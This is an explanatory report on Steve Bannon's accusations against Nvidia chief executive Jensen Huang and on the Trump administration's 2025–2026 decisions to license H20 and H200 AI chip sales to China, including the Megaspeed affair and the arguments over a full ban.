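# Steve Bannon's attacks on Jensen Huang and Nvidia's chip sales to China

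## What did the Trump administration let Nvidia sell to China?

Steve Bannon is an American political strategist and broadcaster. He ran Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign in its final months, was White House chief strategist until August 2017, and since 2019 has hosted War Room, a daily talk show and podcast for Trump's populist base. He wants the United States to stop selling AI chips to China altogether, and he accuses Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading seller, of serving the Chinese Communist Party.

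Huang, who was born in Taiwan and moved to the United States as a child, co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since, except for eleven days in November 2026. The company first made graphics chips for video games. AI companies now use its processors to train and run many of the world's leading models. Nvidia designs the processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, claimed a share of the revenue, and then opened the way for sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. Chinese officials meanwhile discouraged or blocked most of the purchases, so U.S. approvals don't reliably show how many chips reached China.

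### What the chips do and how a licence works

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and using the model means repeatedly multiplying them by other numbers. An AI chip does many thousands of these multiplications at once. Its speed depends on its computing power, measured in operations per second, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move numbers from memory to the circuits that multiply them.

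Training a model, which means setting its parameters by running enormous amounts of text through it, mostly uses computing power. Inference means using the finished model to answer questions. The model generates an answer one word fragment at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for each fragment, so memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck.

The table compares the H20 with the H200 and the H100. The H100 came out in 2022, and US rules have barred its sale to China since that year.

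| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |

Nvidia cut the H20's computing power to about 15% of the H100's because the American limits restricted computing power but not memory bandwidth. It gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100, so an H20 can read through a model of 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, about 57 times a second, compared with about 48 for an H100. That is the H20's best case, since a chip that serves many users at once can also run short of computing power. For training, a company would need six or seven H20s to do the work of one H100.

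Still, a buyer in China could not legally get an H100, so the relevant comparison was with Chinese chips. Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, an NPR story from April 2025, quotes Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry at Tufts University, who judged the H20 "better than many, perhaps most" Chinese chips. He also said Chinese factories could not make enough chips of their own.

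Export controls work through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, lists goods that companies may not ship to certain countries without a licence. The bureau can grant a company's application, refuse it or attach conditions. A licence requirement amounts to a ban if officials presume they will refuse, but sales can go ahead if they weigh each application separately. Even when the bureau grants a licence, customers can choose not to buy, and their government can still block the goods.

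### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a 15% share

The Biden administration set the first limits on chip sales to China in October 2022, and they covered Nvidia's best chips at the time, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia kept selling to China by making the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips. New rules in October 2023 restricted those too, so Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. The H20 was still legal to sell to China when Biden left office in January 2025.

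That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that startled American politicians. DeepSeek had used H20s among other chips, and in February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. Chinese technology firms expected controls, and The Information reported, according to NPR, that they bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025.

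Two anonymous sources told NPR that officials had spent months preparing controls on the H20 and could have imposed them that week. They said the White House put the plan on hold after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, on a Friday in early April. One source linked the change to Nvidia's promise of new investment in American AI data centres. The reporters could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner, so the evidence that attending helped him is mostly the timing.

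The reprieve ended within days, when the government told Nvidia on Monday 14 April that it could no longer sell the H20 in China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs*, 2025). The Trump administration imposed this ban, though some accounts attribute it to Biden, and it hit a chip that Nvidia had built specifically to comply with Biden's rules. The ban was formally a new licence requirement (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge, largely because it was left with chips that few customers outside China had reason to want.

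Huang tried to win over both governments. He landed in Beijing that Thursday at the invitation of a Chinese trade group, Fortune reported, and in May he publicly called the export controls a failure. In July he met Trump in Washington and then flew to Beijing again, where he told customers that Nvidia was reapplying to sell the H20 and that the US government had assured the company it would grant the licences. Huang and other technology executives had been lobbying Trump to allow these sales, according to Kurtenbach (2025), in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*. The week before Huang's announcement, Nvidia had become the first company with a market value above $4 trillion.

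Huang's lobbying and the US-China trade talks both pushed toward the reversal, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. During the trade war, China, which supplies around 90% of the world's rare earths, had suspended exports of metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, thinks this pressure probably helped get the chips back on sale, and the analyst Ray Wang told him that the H20 licences were part of the trade truce. In the same negotiations, American officials relaxed controls on chip design software and aircraft parts, which are not Nvidia products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, played down the concession by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

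Trump confirmed on 11 August that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from China in exchange for licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip and AMD's comparable MI308. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the arrangement a "beta test" for other industries. Trump also suggested that he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips.

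Chinese officials then curbed sales of Nvidia's chips, as the April ban had. They warned companies in government-related work against the chips. After a White House adviser suggested building location tracking into chips to catch smugglers, they also summoned Nvidia executives to explain whether the H20 contained security risks. In September they banned another Nvidia chip made only for China after concluding that domestic processors were now comparable, according to City AM's *Nvidia boss tells China 'We won't operate where we're not wanted'*.

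By October Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). Quartz's *Nvidia isn't going back to China anytime soon, CEO signals* reports that in November he told reporters in Taiwan that any return was "up to China".

The sales figures support him. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million, compared with the $16 billion that Chinese firms had reportedly spent in the first three months of the year. The government's 15% share would be about $7.5 million.

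### The H200 and the 25% charge

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in the autumn of 2025, and in December announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% charge. This was a much bigger concession than the H20, because the H200 has the full computing power of the H100, six to seven times that of the H20, and more and faster memory than either. Nvidia's newer chips stayed off limits, but no Chinese chip matched the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

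The licensing change followed in January 2026. Officials would review applications for the H200 one by one, subject to security conditions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, credits months of lobbying by Huang for the change and explains how the charge works. The chips travel from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff, and then go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why officials chose an import tariff over another revenue share.

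By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The fullest figures come from licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the department approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That total includes AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Tencent was allowed 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000; AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) adds 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added only after their licences were approved.

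### What reached China

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by the time Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing at the last minute in May 2026, Semafor reported. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The House records are consistent with this. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, reports that their entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", but the records end in May, so they don't show whether any chips shipped later.

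Chinese officials had set up their own licensing system. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Information had reported in July that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in all. Chinese officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and to favour domestic processors for inference.

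Nvidia's accounts show that its chip sales to China started late and stayed small. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that H200s made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China in the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, but it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there. That was about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue it had predicted for the quarter.

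Far more chips reached Hong Kong. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there because Chinese officials would not approve large-scale imports. The $2.4 billion is very unlikely to include most of these chips, since it would come to only $4,000 a chip if it covered them all. Sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, or over 750,000 yuan a chip, and even a year earlier the server had cost about a third of that. Intermediaries were also moving small quantities across the border, but Reuters' sources did not say how many.

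The argument about the H200 tends to obscure Chinese orders for a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia fills these orders, they will bring in far more than it has earned from the H200 in China. A ban on the H200 alone would not affect them, but ending all AI chip sales, as Bannon demands, would stop them.

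On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who was standing in for Huang, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, though the company's forecast again included no such sales.

Huang resigned on 12 November. In a letter dated 11 November on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), senators wrote that he had acknowledged a close personal relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips, and that press reports described her as a Chinese intelligence operative. China denies the espionage allegations. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened on his behalf, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). The board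 said it was confident, based on input from senior levels of the US government, that his return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). As of early December, Nvidia had not announced any resumption of the H200 shipments.

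## What has Bannon accused Huang of, and on what grounds?

By the time Huang resigned in November 2026, Bannon had been accusing him of serving Chinese interests for more than a year. He usually calls Huang an "agent of influence", meaning a person who uses their position to advance a foreign state's interests, whether or not that state directs or pays them. That makes the charge much harder to disprove than spying, though it is also less serious. But Bannon has also called for Huang's arrest, which would require evidence of a crime.

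### The "badge of shame" remark

Bannon's earliest reliably dated attack is from late September 2025. He is on air daily, so he may well have attacked Huang in July, when Trump lifted the H20 ban, or in August, when Trump announced the 15% share. But the main press accounts of the feud quote nothing from either month, so his immediate reaction to the H20 reversal is uncertain.

The September row began with Huang's appearance on BG2, a podcast about technology and investing. Huang told the hosts that Chinese leaders said they wanted foreign companies to come and compete in their market, and added, "I take it at face value". Transformer's March 2026 article *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump* quotes the passage. Huang then said he had first heard the phrase "China hawk" only a few years earlier. He said people wore the label as if it were a badge of honour, but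 "It's a badge of shame. There's no question."

Trump had campaigned on confronting China, so Huang was insulting much of the administration that licensed his chips. Several people in and around the White House contacted Transformer's reporter about the clip, dismayed to varying degrees.

Bannon replied on War Room. The fullest account, a Chinese-language report by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk that draws on the German broadcaster DW, says he called for Huang's arrest, said the White House should stop letting Huang in, and argued that Huang's background and every move marked him as an agent of Chinese influence. Transformer confirms in English that Bannon called for the arrest on his show.

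Bannon's grounds that day seem to have had little to do with chips. According to unwire.hk, the accusation arose from Huang's recent criticism of immigration policy. Huang had said that rules keeping Chinese researchers from studying and working in the United States damaged the American dream, an opinion he could not be prosecuted for holding. He had not consistently opposed Trump on immigration. He had welcomed the president's $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, while suggesting that it might be too high.

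Other China hawks were angry too, though their complaints were narrower. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said it was unpatriotic to help China's military build AI systems. Michael Lucci, who founded the advocacy group State Armor, asked Huang to show more empathy for the people the Chinese Communist Party persecutes. An essay in Domino Theory described Huang's comments as "tantamount to carrying water" for the party, but suggested he made them because he answers to Nvidia's shareholders, who gain if China's market opens.

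### From "agent of influence" to "arms dealer"

The press accounts also quote no remark by Bannon about Huang from December 2025, when Trump decided to allow the H200 into China. Bannon's next dated comments are in the Transformer article of March 2026. The reporter spoke to several Trump allies who resented Huang's access to the president, and most of them asked for anonymity, but Bannon spoke on the record.

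Bannon told Transformer that Huang "doesn't respect anybody in the government" and called him "an agent of influence for the CCP". He also admired Huang, describing him as "what Trump would call a killer", a man who had struggled for what he had, and one of very few people in history who could claim to have shaped the future. Bannon portrays someone who bulldozes every official he meets and wields power on the scale of a state, which makes Huang an unlikely instrument of another government. The accusation is still possible under Bannon's definition of an agent of influence, which doesn't require anyone in Beijing to be in charge.

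The article itself said there was no evidence that Huang was a foreign agent. It also said that Bannon and the anonymous critics had motives of their own, from distrust of the AI industry to jealousy of Huang's closeness to Trump.

Bannon gave a more substantial reason on War Room on 10 April 2026, while discussing Anthropic's Mythos model. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the big banks because they were worried about the model's hacking abilities. AI companies often argue that regulation would let China win. Bannon called this a lie, saying that American "oligarchs", including Huang, "have provided the entire ecosystem" for China's AI. He listed chips, money, credit, training and university places. These remarks come from StationLM's *Episode 5289* (2026), a machine-made transcript that spells Huang's name "Jensen Wong".

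This argument is at least about something Nvidia did. The company sold China large numbers of chips for years, but it did so legally, and from late 2022 it sold chips designed to meet American limits. When Bannon made this argument, it had not yet sold any H200s there. If lawful sales make Huang an agent of influence, then the officials who licensed them and the president who overruled the objections would seem to be agents too.

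After the resignation, Bannon claimed vindication. *The right's battle to pull Trump away from Big Tech* (Curi, 2026) quoted a text message on 16 November in which he said he had called Huang a CCP agent of influence "a thousand times" and that it was an "OPEN SECRET". He also repeated his demand to cut off all the chips. The quoted message contains no new evidence.

On 2 December, the day before Huang was due to testify to the Senate, Bannon cut away from War Room's coverage of Trump's tour of a White House museum to talk about Nvidia. *Steve Bannon Angrily Dumps Out of Trump’s White House Tour* (Austin, 2026) reports that he called Huang an "arms dealer" and said chips had become a "second kind of nuclear weapon". Bannon usually accuses Huang of being an agent of influence, which would mean he was working to advance the buyer's interests rather than selling to whoever pays, for profit.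 "Arms dealer" is closer to what the evidence shows about Huang's motives, although it leaves out the licences.

### The same label for Elon Musk

Bannon had earlier described Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, the same way. In early 2025, when Musk was constantly at Trump's side, Bannon called him "an agent of influence for the Chinese Communist Party", according to NOTUS's *Steve Bannon Isn’t Backing Down From His Feud With Elon Musk*. Musk had recently angered Bannon by defending visas for skilled workers.

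By June, when Musk and Trump fell out in public, Bannon was calling Musk a "Chinese agent" without qualification. In an interview with UnHerd (2025), he based this mainly on Musk's business interests, citing Tesla's factory in Shanghai and press reports of Musk's close ties to Beijing. He also alleged that Musk had tried to bring Xi Jinping to Trump's inauguration and had forced his way into a Pentagon briefing on war plans for China. He called for Musk's deportation and, three months later, for Huang's arrest.

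Both men had large business interests in China and influence with the president, and both favored skilled immigration, which Bannon detests. Bannon could still be right about either man, but his grounds for the label would also apply to many other American executives with sales in China, so it tells us little about Huang in particular.

### Does Huang's advocacy suit Beijing?

Bannon's attacks mix three claims that need quite different evidence: that what Huang argues for is good for the Chinese government, that the Chinese government directs him, and that he has broken the law.

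Some of what Huang asks for clearly matches what Chinese officials want. They object to American export controls, and he has campaigned against them. They would also welcome an American chief executive vouching for their promises to foreign investors, defending Chinese researchers' access to the United States, and telling China hawks to be ashamed of themselves.

The match is much looser on chips. Huang argues that the US should sell them to China so that China depends on American technology. Croucher (2026), in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*, traces this argument from May 2025, when Huang complained that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50% as local rivals moved in. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China had abundant energy and could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, so a ban would not stop its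 AI companies and would only hand the market to Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese laboratory that builds on Nvidia's hardware pays an American company, trains its engineers on American tools and finds it expensive to switch. Lutnick has made the same case, saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

At his Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang also argued that more sales around the world mean more tax revenue, and so more money for the American military (Spiering, 2026, *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang*).

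Chinese officials don't want their country to become addicted to American chips. They told companies to stop ordering the H20, reportedly because they found Lutnick's remark insulting, and they later let in only a small fraction of the H200s that Washington had approved. This reluctance casts doubt on the claim that Huang was pressing for what Beijing wanted. Chinese officials seem to want a limited supply of the best chips and protection for domestic chipmakers, while Nvidia wants to sell as many chips as it can.

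Croucher also sets out a good reply to Huang. Chinese dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if it controls the supply, and chips that reach China through smugglers or middlemen provide computing power without that leverage. Any chip that arrives also helps its Chinese owner, whatever the seller hoped. So Bannon has a fair point that some of what Huang wants would benefit China, but that is a criticism of a policy, and it applies equally to Lutnick and Trump.

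### Resignation, Megaspeed and reinstatement

A more serious allegation emerged in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November amid press reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang (no relation), who until 2025 led Megaspeed, Nvidia's customer in Singapore. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nobody has proved this, and Croucher notes that it is unknown whether she was helping Chinese intelligence at all. Megaspeed has also been accused of passing some of its chips to blacklisted Chinese buyers, which it strongly denies.

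The Justice Department had a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and Nvidia's board commissioned an independent inquiry. The Commerce Department had also been looking into whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China, but it stopped. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the halt came after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department and adds that, as of 11 November, no charges had been reported against Nvidia or Megaspeed. The accounts are compatible. Agencies often pause their own inquiries to avoid disrupting a criminal case, so the pause alone is weak evidence of a cover-up.

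Trump kept praising Huang throughout, and called him a "Legend" after he resigned. The resignation set off a market panic, and Trump pressed the board to take Huang back, which it did on 23 November. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang later told senators the president had phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board.

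### Does Beijing direct him?

There is no public evidence that China directs Huang, such as instructions from Chinese officials, payments, a threat that he gave in to, or an intelligence finding that he had agreed to help.

The Megaspeed affair makes the question more reasonable than it was in September 2025. If Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, China had someone very close to the head of the most important American chip company. That would make Jensen Huang a target, but showing that he served China would require evidence that he knowingly passed something on or changed his position because of her.

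Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, pursued this on 3 December. He pointed out that spies influence people as well as collect information, and that Huang had been lobbying against export controls while seeing her. According to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Huang said under oath that he met her at the end of 2023, at a dinner Nvidia was hosting in Southeast Asia for new cloud customers. He said he did not recall anyone suggesting to him that she might have ties to Chinese intelligence until he read it in a recent New York Times story. In his written testimony, he denied ever giving her sensitive or confidential information.

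These answers rest largely on Huang's word, and he had not told his board about the relationship. But the dates help him, because Nvidia was already designing chips to preserve its Chinese business after the limits of October 2022, about a year before he says he met her. The company's interest in the Chinese market can be explained without espionage. A Republican in the AI industry who was quite critical of Huang told Transformer that he needs "diversity in his revenue".

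Gallego reached a similar view but put it more harshly. "You sold us out just to keep that stock market high," he told Huang. He doubted that Huang shared the Chinese Communist Party's ideology or had sold chips to Megaspeed out of love.

The official statements in Huang's favour are also weaker than they sound. Trump claimed that the Justice Department had investigated Huang and cleared him. Vance said on 25 November that officials had told him Huang was not under investigation, though Vance also said he had seen no evidence of a crime (EconoTimes, *Vance Says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was Not Investigated by Justice Department*, 2026). *US Justice Department did not open probe into Jensen Huang before reinstatement* (Rosenzweig-Ziff, Banco and colleagues, 2026) cites three people familiar with the matter who said there had been no formal investigation of Huang before Trump pushed for his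 return.

Attorney General Todd Blanche had instead relied on continuing investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer. Those investigations had found no sign that Huang was working for China or had knowingly let sensitive technology reach it, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). This is some evidence in Huang's favor, because investigators had obtained documents and interviews from Nvidia. But Nvidia was not their target, and an investigation of a customer could easily miss a chief executive's private dealings. Neither the resignation nor the reinstatement therefore establishes whether Huang did anything wrong.

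### Did he break a law?

Arguing for a policy that a foreign government likes is legal in the United States, so the arrest Bannon has called for would require a specific offence. There are two obvious candidates. One is acting under a foreign government's direction without notifying the authorities, but evidence of such direction is missing. The other is wilfully breaching the export controls, for which prosecutors would have to show that Huang knew restricted chips were going to forbidden buyers.

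Huang has conceded that smuggling occurs, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the chips are diverted after manufacturers have built them into servers, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that the final users were not his customers and that identifying them was a real problem. Nvidia has since developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. Mollman and Feldman report that, after the hearing, the company said Huang had made clear that it complies with the export laws. Neither he nor Nvidia seems to have answered Bannon by name, and Nvidia did not respond to Transformer's questions.

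Ignorance is only a partial defence, because deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge under the export rules. That gives some legal weight to an accusation by Representative Brian Mast. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Senators in Televised Hearing* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" about national security after House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Huang partly conceded the criticism in his prepared remarks for the Senate, acknowledging that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". This admits poor judgement, but a prosecutor would need proof that he suspected a particular customer and chose not to look.

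Gallego also raised Huang's disclosures for his security clearance. Huang said he did not recall filling out the forms himself and that his lawyer thought they had been completed properly. Knowingly giving a false answer on such a form can be a crime, but it would not show that Huang had worked for China.

On 6 December Blanche told ABC that there was no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang, while the chair of the House China committee said Huang was not credible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). If investigators find that Megaspeed diverted chips and that Huang knew, Bannon will have his grounds for an arrest, but he would still need separate evidence that Huang acted for Beijing rather than to make the sale.

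## Why does Bannon want every chip sale to China stopped?

Bannon urged the US government to cut China off from Western technology in 2020, years before his known attacks on Huang. His case for a ban rests on a broader argument about the Chinese Communist Party and the Americans who, he thinks, made it rich, so it doesn't depend on the "agent of influence" charge being true.

### From the "Faustian pact" to a ban on chips

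He makes the argument in pieces, across interviews and speeches. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The Chinese Communist Party is the greatest external threat to the United States.
2. American business and political leaders made the Party strong, and profited from doing so.
3. Selling China advanced technology continues that pattern.
4. The United States can still do the Party great harm by cutting it off, but it will lose that power if it waits.
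5. So the United States should decouple at once and stop selling chips.

The first two claims dominated Bannon's speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025. Stepman (2025), in *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It ‘Existential’ Threat*, reports that Bannon called everything other than Beijing a sideshow. He said the American ruling class, including many Republicans, had made a "Faustian pact" that enriched China and the tech "oligarchs" at ordinary Americans' expense. He wanted to "hard decouple starting tomorrow morning", send hundreds of thousands of Chinese students home and cut off China's supply of Iranian oil.

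Bannon had explained his reasoning in more detail five years earlier, in the interview *Steve Bannon on Hong Kong, Covid-19, and the War with China* (Barboza, 2020). American factories had moved to China, he said, and Wall Street had paid for the move, largely with the pension savings of the workers who lost out. He expected China to combine chip design, AI and robotics and reduce the United States to a "tributary state" that exported pigs, oil and timber. His remedy was to deny China all Western capital and technology until the Communist Party broke and the Chinese people overthrew it. His example was ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that he said would have collapsed within 90 days without foreign components. He called this leverage "tremendous" but said "we're not going to have that forever."

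By November 2026, Bannon had summarized his position in a text message, which Curi quotes: "We need to actually cut OFF ALL THE CHIPS NOW."

Bannon wants to bring down China's government, which helps explain why he wants to stop every chip sale. Someone who only wanted to keep a technological lead could settle for withholding the best chips. Many people who want to sell chips to China also accept that it is a dangerous rival. Chris Miller, the semiconductor historian, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025 that supporters and opponents of the sales agree it matters who leads in AI but disagree about how the United States can stay ahead. He added that American strategy had not been to make China poorer.

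The claim about American elites is weaker support for a chip ban than Bannon suggests. Americans lost jobs when manufacturers moved factories to China, but Nvidia's chip sales there bring money to an American company without closing any American factories. The sales continue the old pattern only if they give China something important that it couldn't otherwise get, which depends on what China can make for itself.

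### Distrust of the AI companies

Most defenders of chip controls want American companies to win the AI race, but Bannon distrusts those companies too. On War Room in November 2025, he mocked their leaders as "boy geniuses" who were "completely and totally incompetent" outside a narrow area of technology, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025).

He also thinks they exaggerate the race for their own benefit. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, from 2025, he said the "oligarchs" were warning that China was ahead because they wanted to keep antitrust officials from breaking up their companies and to get a $500 billion government bailout. In the same interview he predicted that AI would soon wipe out the entry-level office jobs that people usually do in their twenties.

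In May 2026 Bannon joined more than 60 other Trump allies in signing a letter, organised by the conservative group Humans First, that asked the president to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* notes that many of the signers were pastors. The signers compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, and warned that models could soon help people design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that they wanted an executive order. But the prevailing view in the White House, according to Axios' *Scoop*, was that America would win by keeping regulation light. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

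The chip ban complements the letter. If officials hold up American models for testing, Chinese laboratories gain time to catch up, and denying them chips is a way to offset some of that gain. Bannon says American companies enable much of China's progress, so the government could slow both countries down. Executives who warn that regulation would let China win tend to treat that progress as something the United States can't affect.

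The positions are harder to reconcile if the danger lies in the technology itself, as the comparison with nuclear materials suggests. Vetting in Washington doesn't protect against a dangerous Chinese model. China would also have less reason to agree to limits on AI if it had its own chips and almost no trade with the United States. And whenever Nvidia is short of manufacturing capacity, the chips it can't sell to China will probably go to the American AI companies that Bannon distrusts.

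Much of this depends on whether China needs American chips. If it does, the United States can accept slowing its own companies a little, but if China already has enough chips, a ban won't make up for the time those companies lose to vetting.

### Why Huang and Lutnick want to sell

Huang made his case at length in December 2025, the month Trump decided to allow the H200 into China. In *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS, he compares AI chips to 5G mobile networks. Other countries shut the Chinese company Huawei out of their networks, he says, but it grew large serving a billion phone users at home and then sold its equipment across the developing world. He expects the same to happen with AI chips. He says half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and if they can't use Nvidia's products, they will build a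 complete Chinese alternative and export it.

This is a serious argument, and part of it has already come true. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls Huawei the most credible foreign challenger to Nvidia and says American export controls are among the policies that give the company a "captive market" in China. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

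Lutnick's aim of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology depends mainly on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips using CUDA, which the company introduced in 2006. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published in July 2025, judged CUDA far easier to deploy and maintain than Huawei's equivalent. A laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips loses time to its rivals while it rewrites and retests a lot of code.

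Bannon's own example, ZTE, partly supports Lutnick. In 2018, when the US government stopped American companies from supplying ZTE, the company had to halt most of its operations, and Trump lifted the ban after Xi appealed to him. The ban hurt because ZTE had spent years building its products around American parts. If the US sold nothing to China, it would have no supply to cut off. But the ZTE ban also made Chinese officials much less willing to let their companies depend on an American supplier.

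### How many chips can China make?

In May 2026 Huang went further and said that China "obviously has all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. The second claim is much better supported than the first.

Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei based that forecast on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The research firm Bernstein projected that Huawei would have about half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%, down from 39% in 2024, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*.

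Those shares don't show whether China has enough chips, because Nvidia can lose most of a market when governments block its sales, even if customers there still want more chips than they can buy. By May 2026, companies had asked Washington for licences to send 3.4 million American chips to China, which suggests that the country doesn't have all it needs. Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Its $12 billion for a whole year is less than a seventh of what Nvidia's data-centre business took in during a single quarter of 2026.

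The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, compares the total computing power of the AI chips Huawei and Nvidia produce. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it describes as very generous. Even then, Huawei's total would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huang had warned that China's chip industry was doubling every year and would soon catch up. In this calculation, Huawei's production at least doubles every year, but Huawei still falls further behind because Nvidia makes more and better chips.

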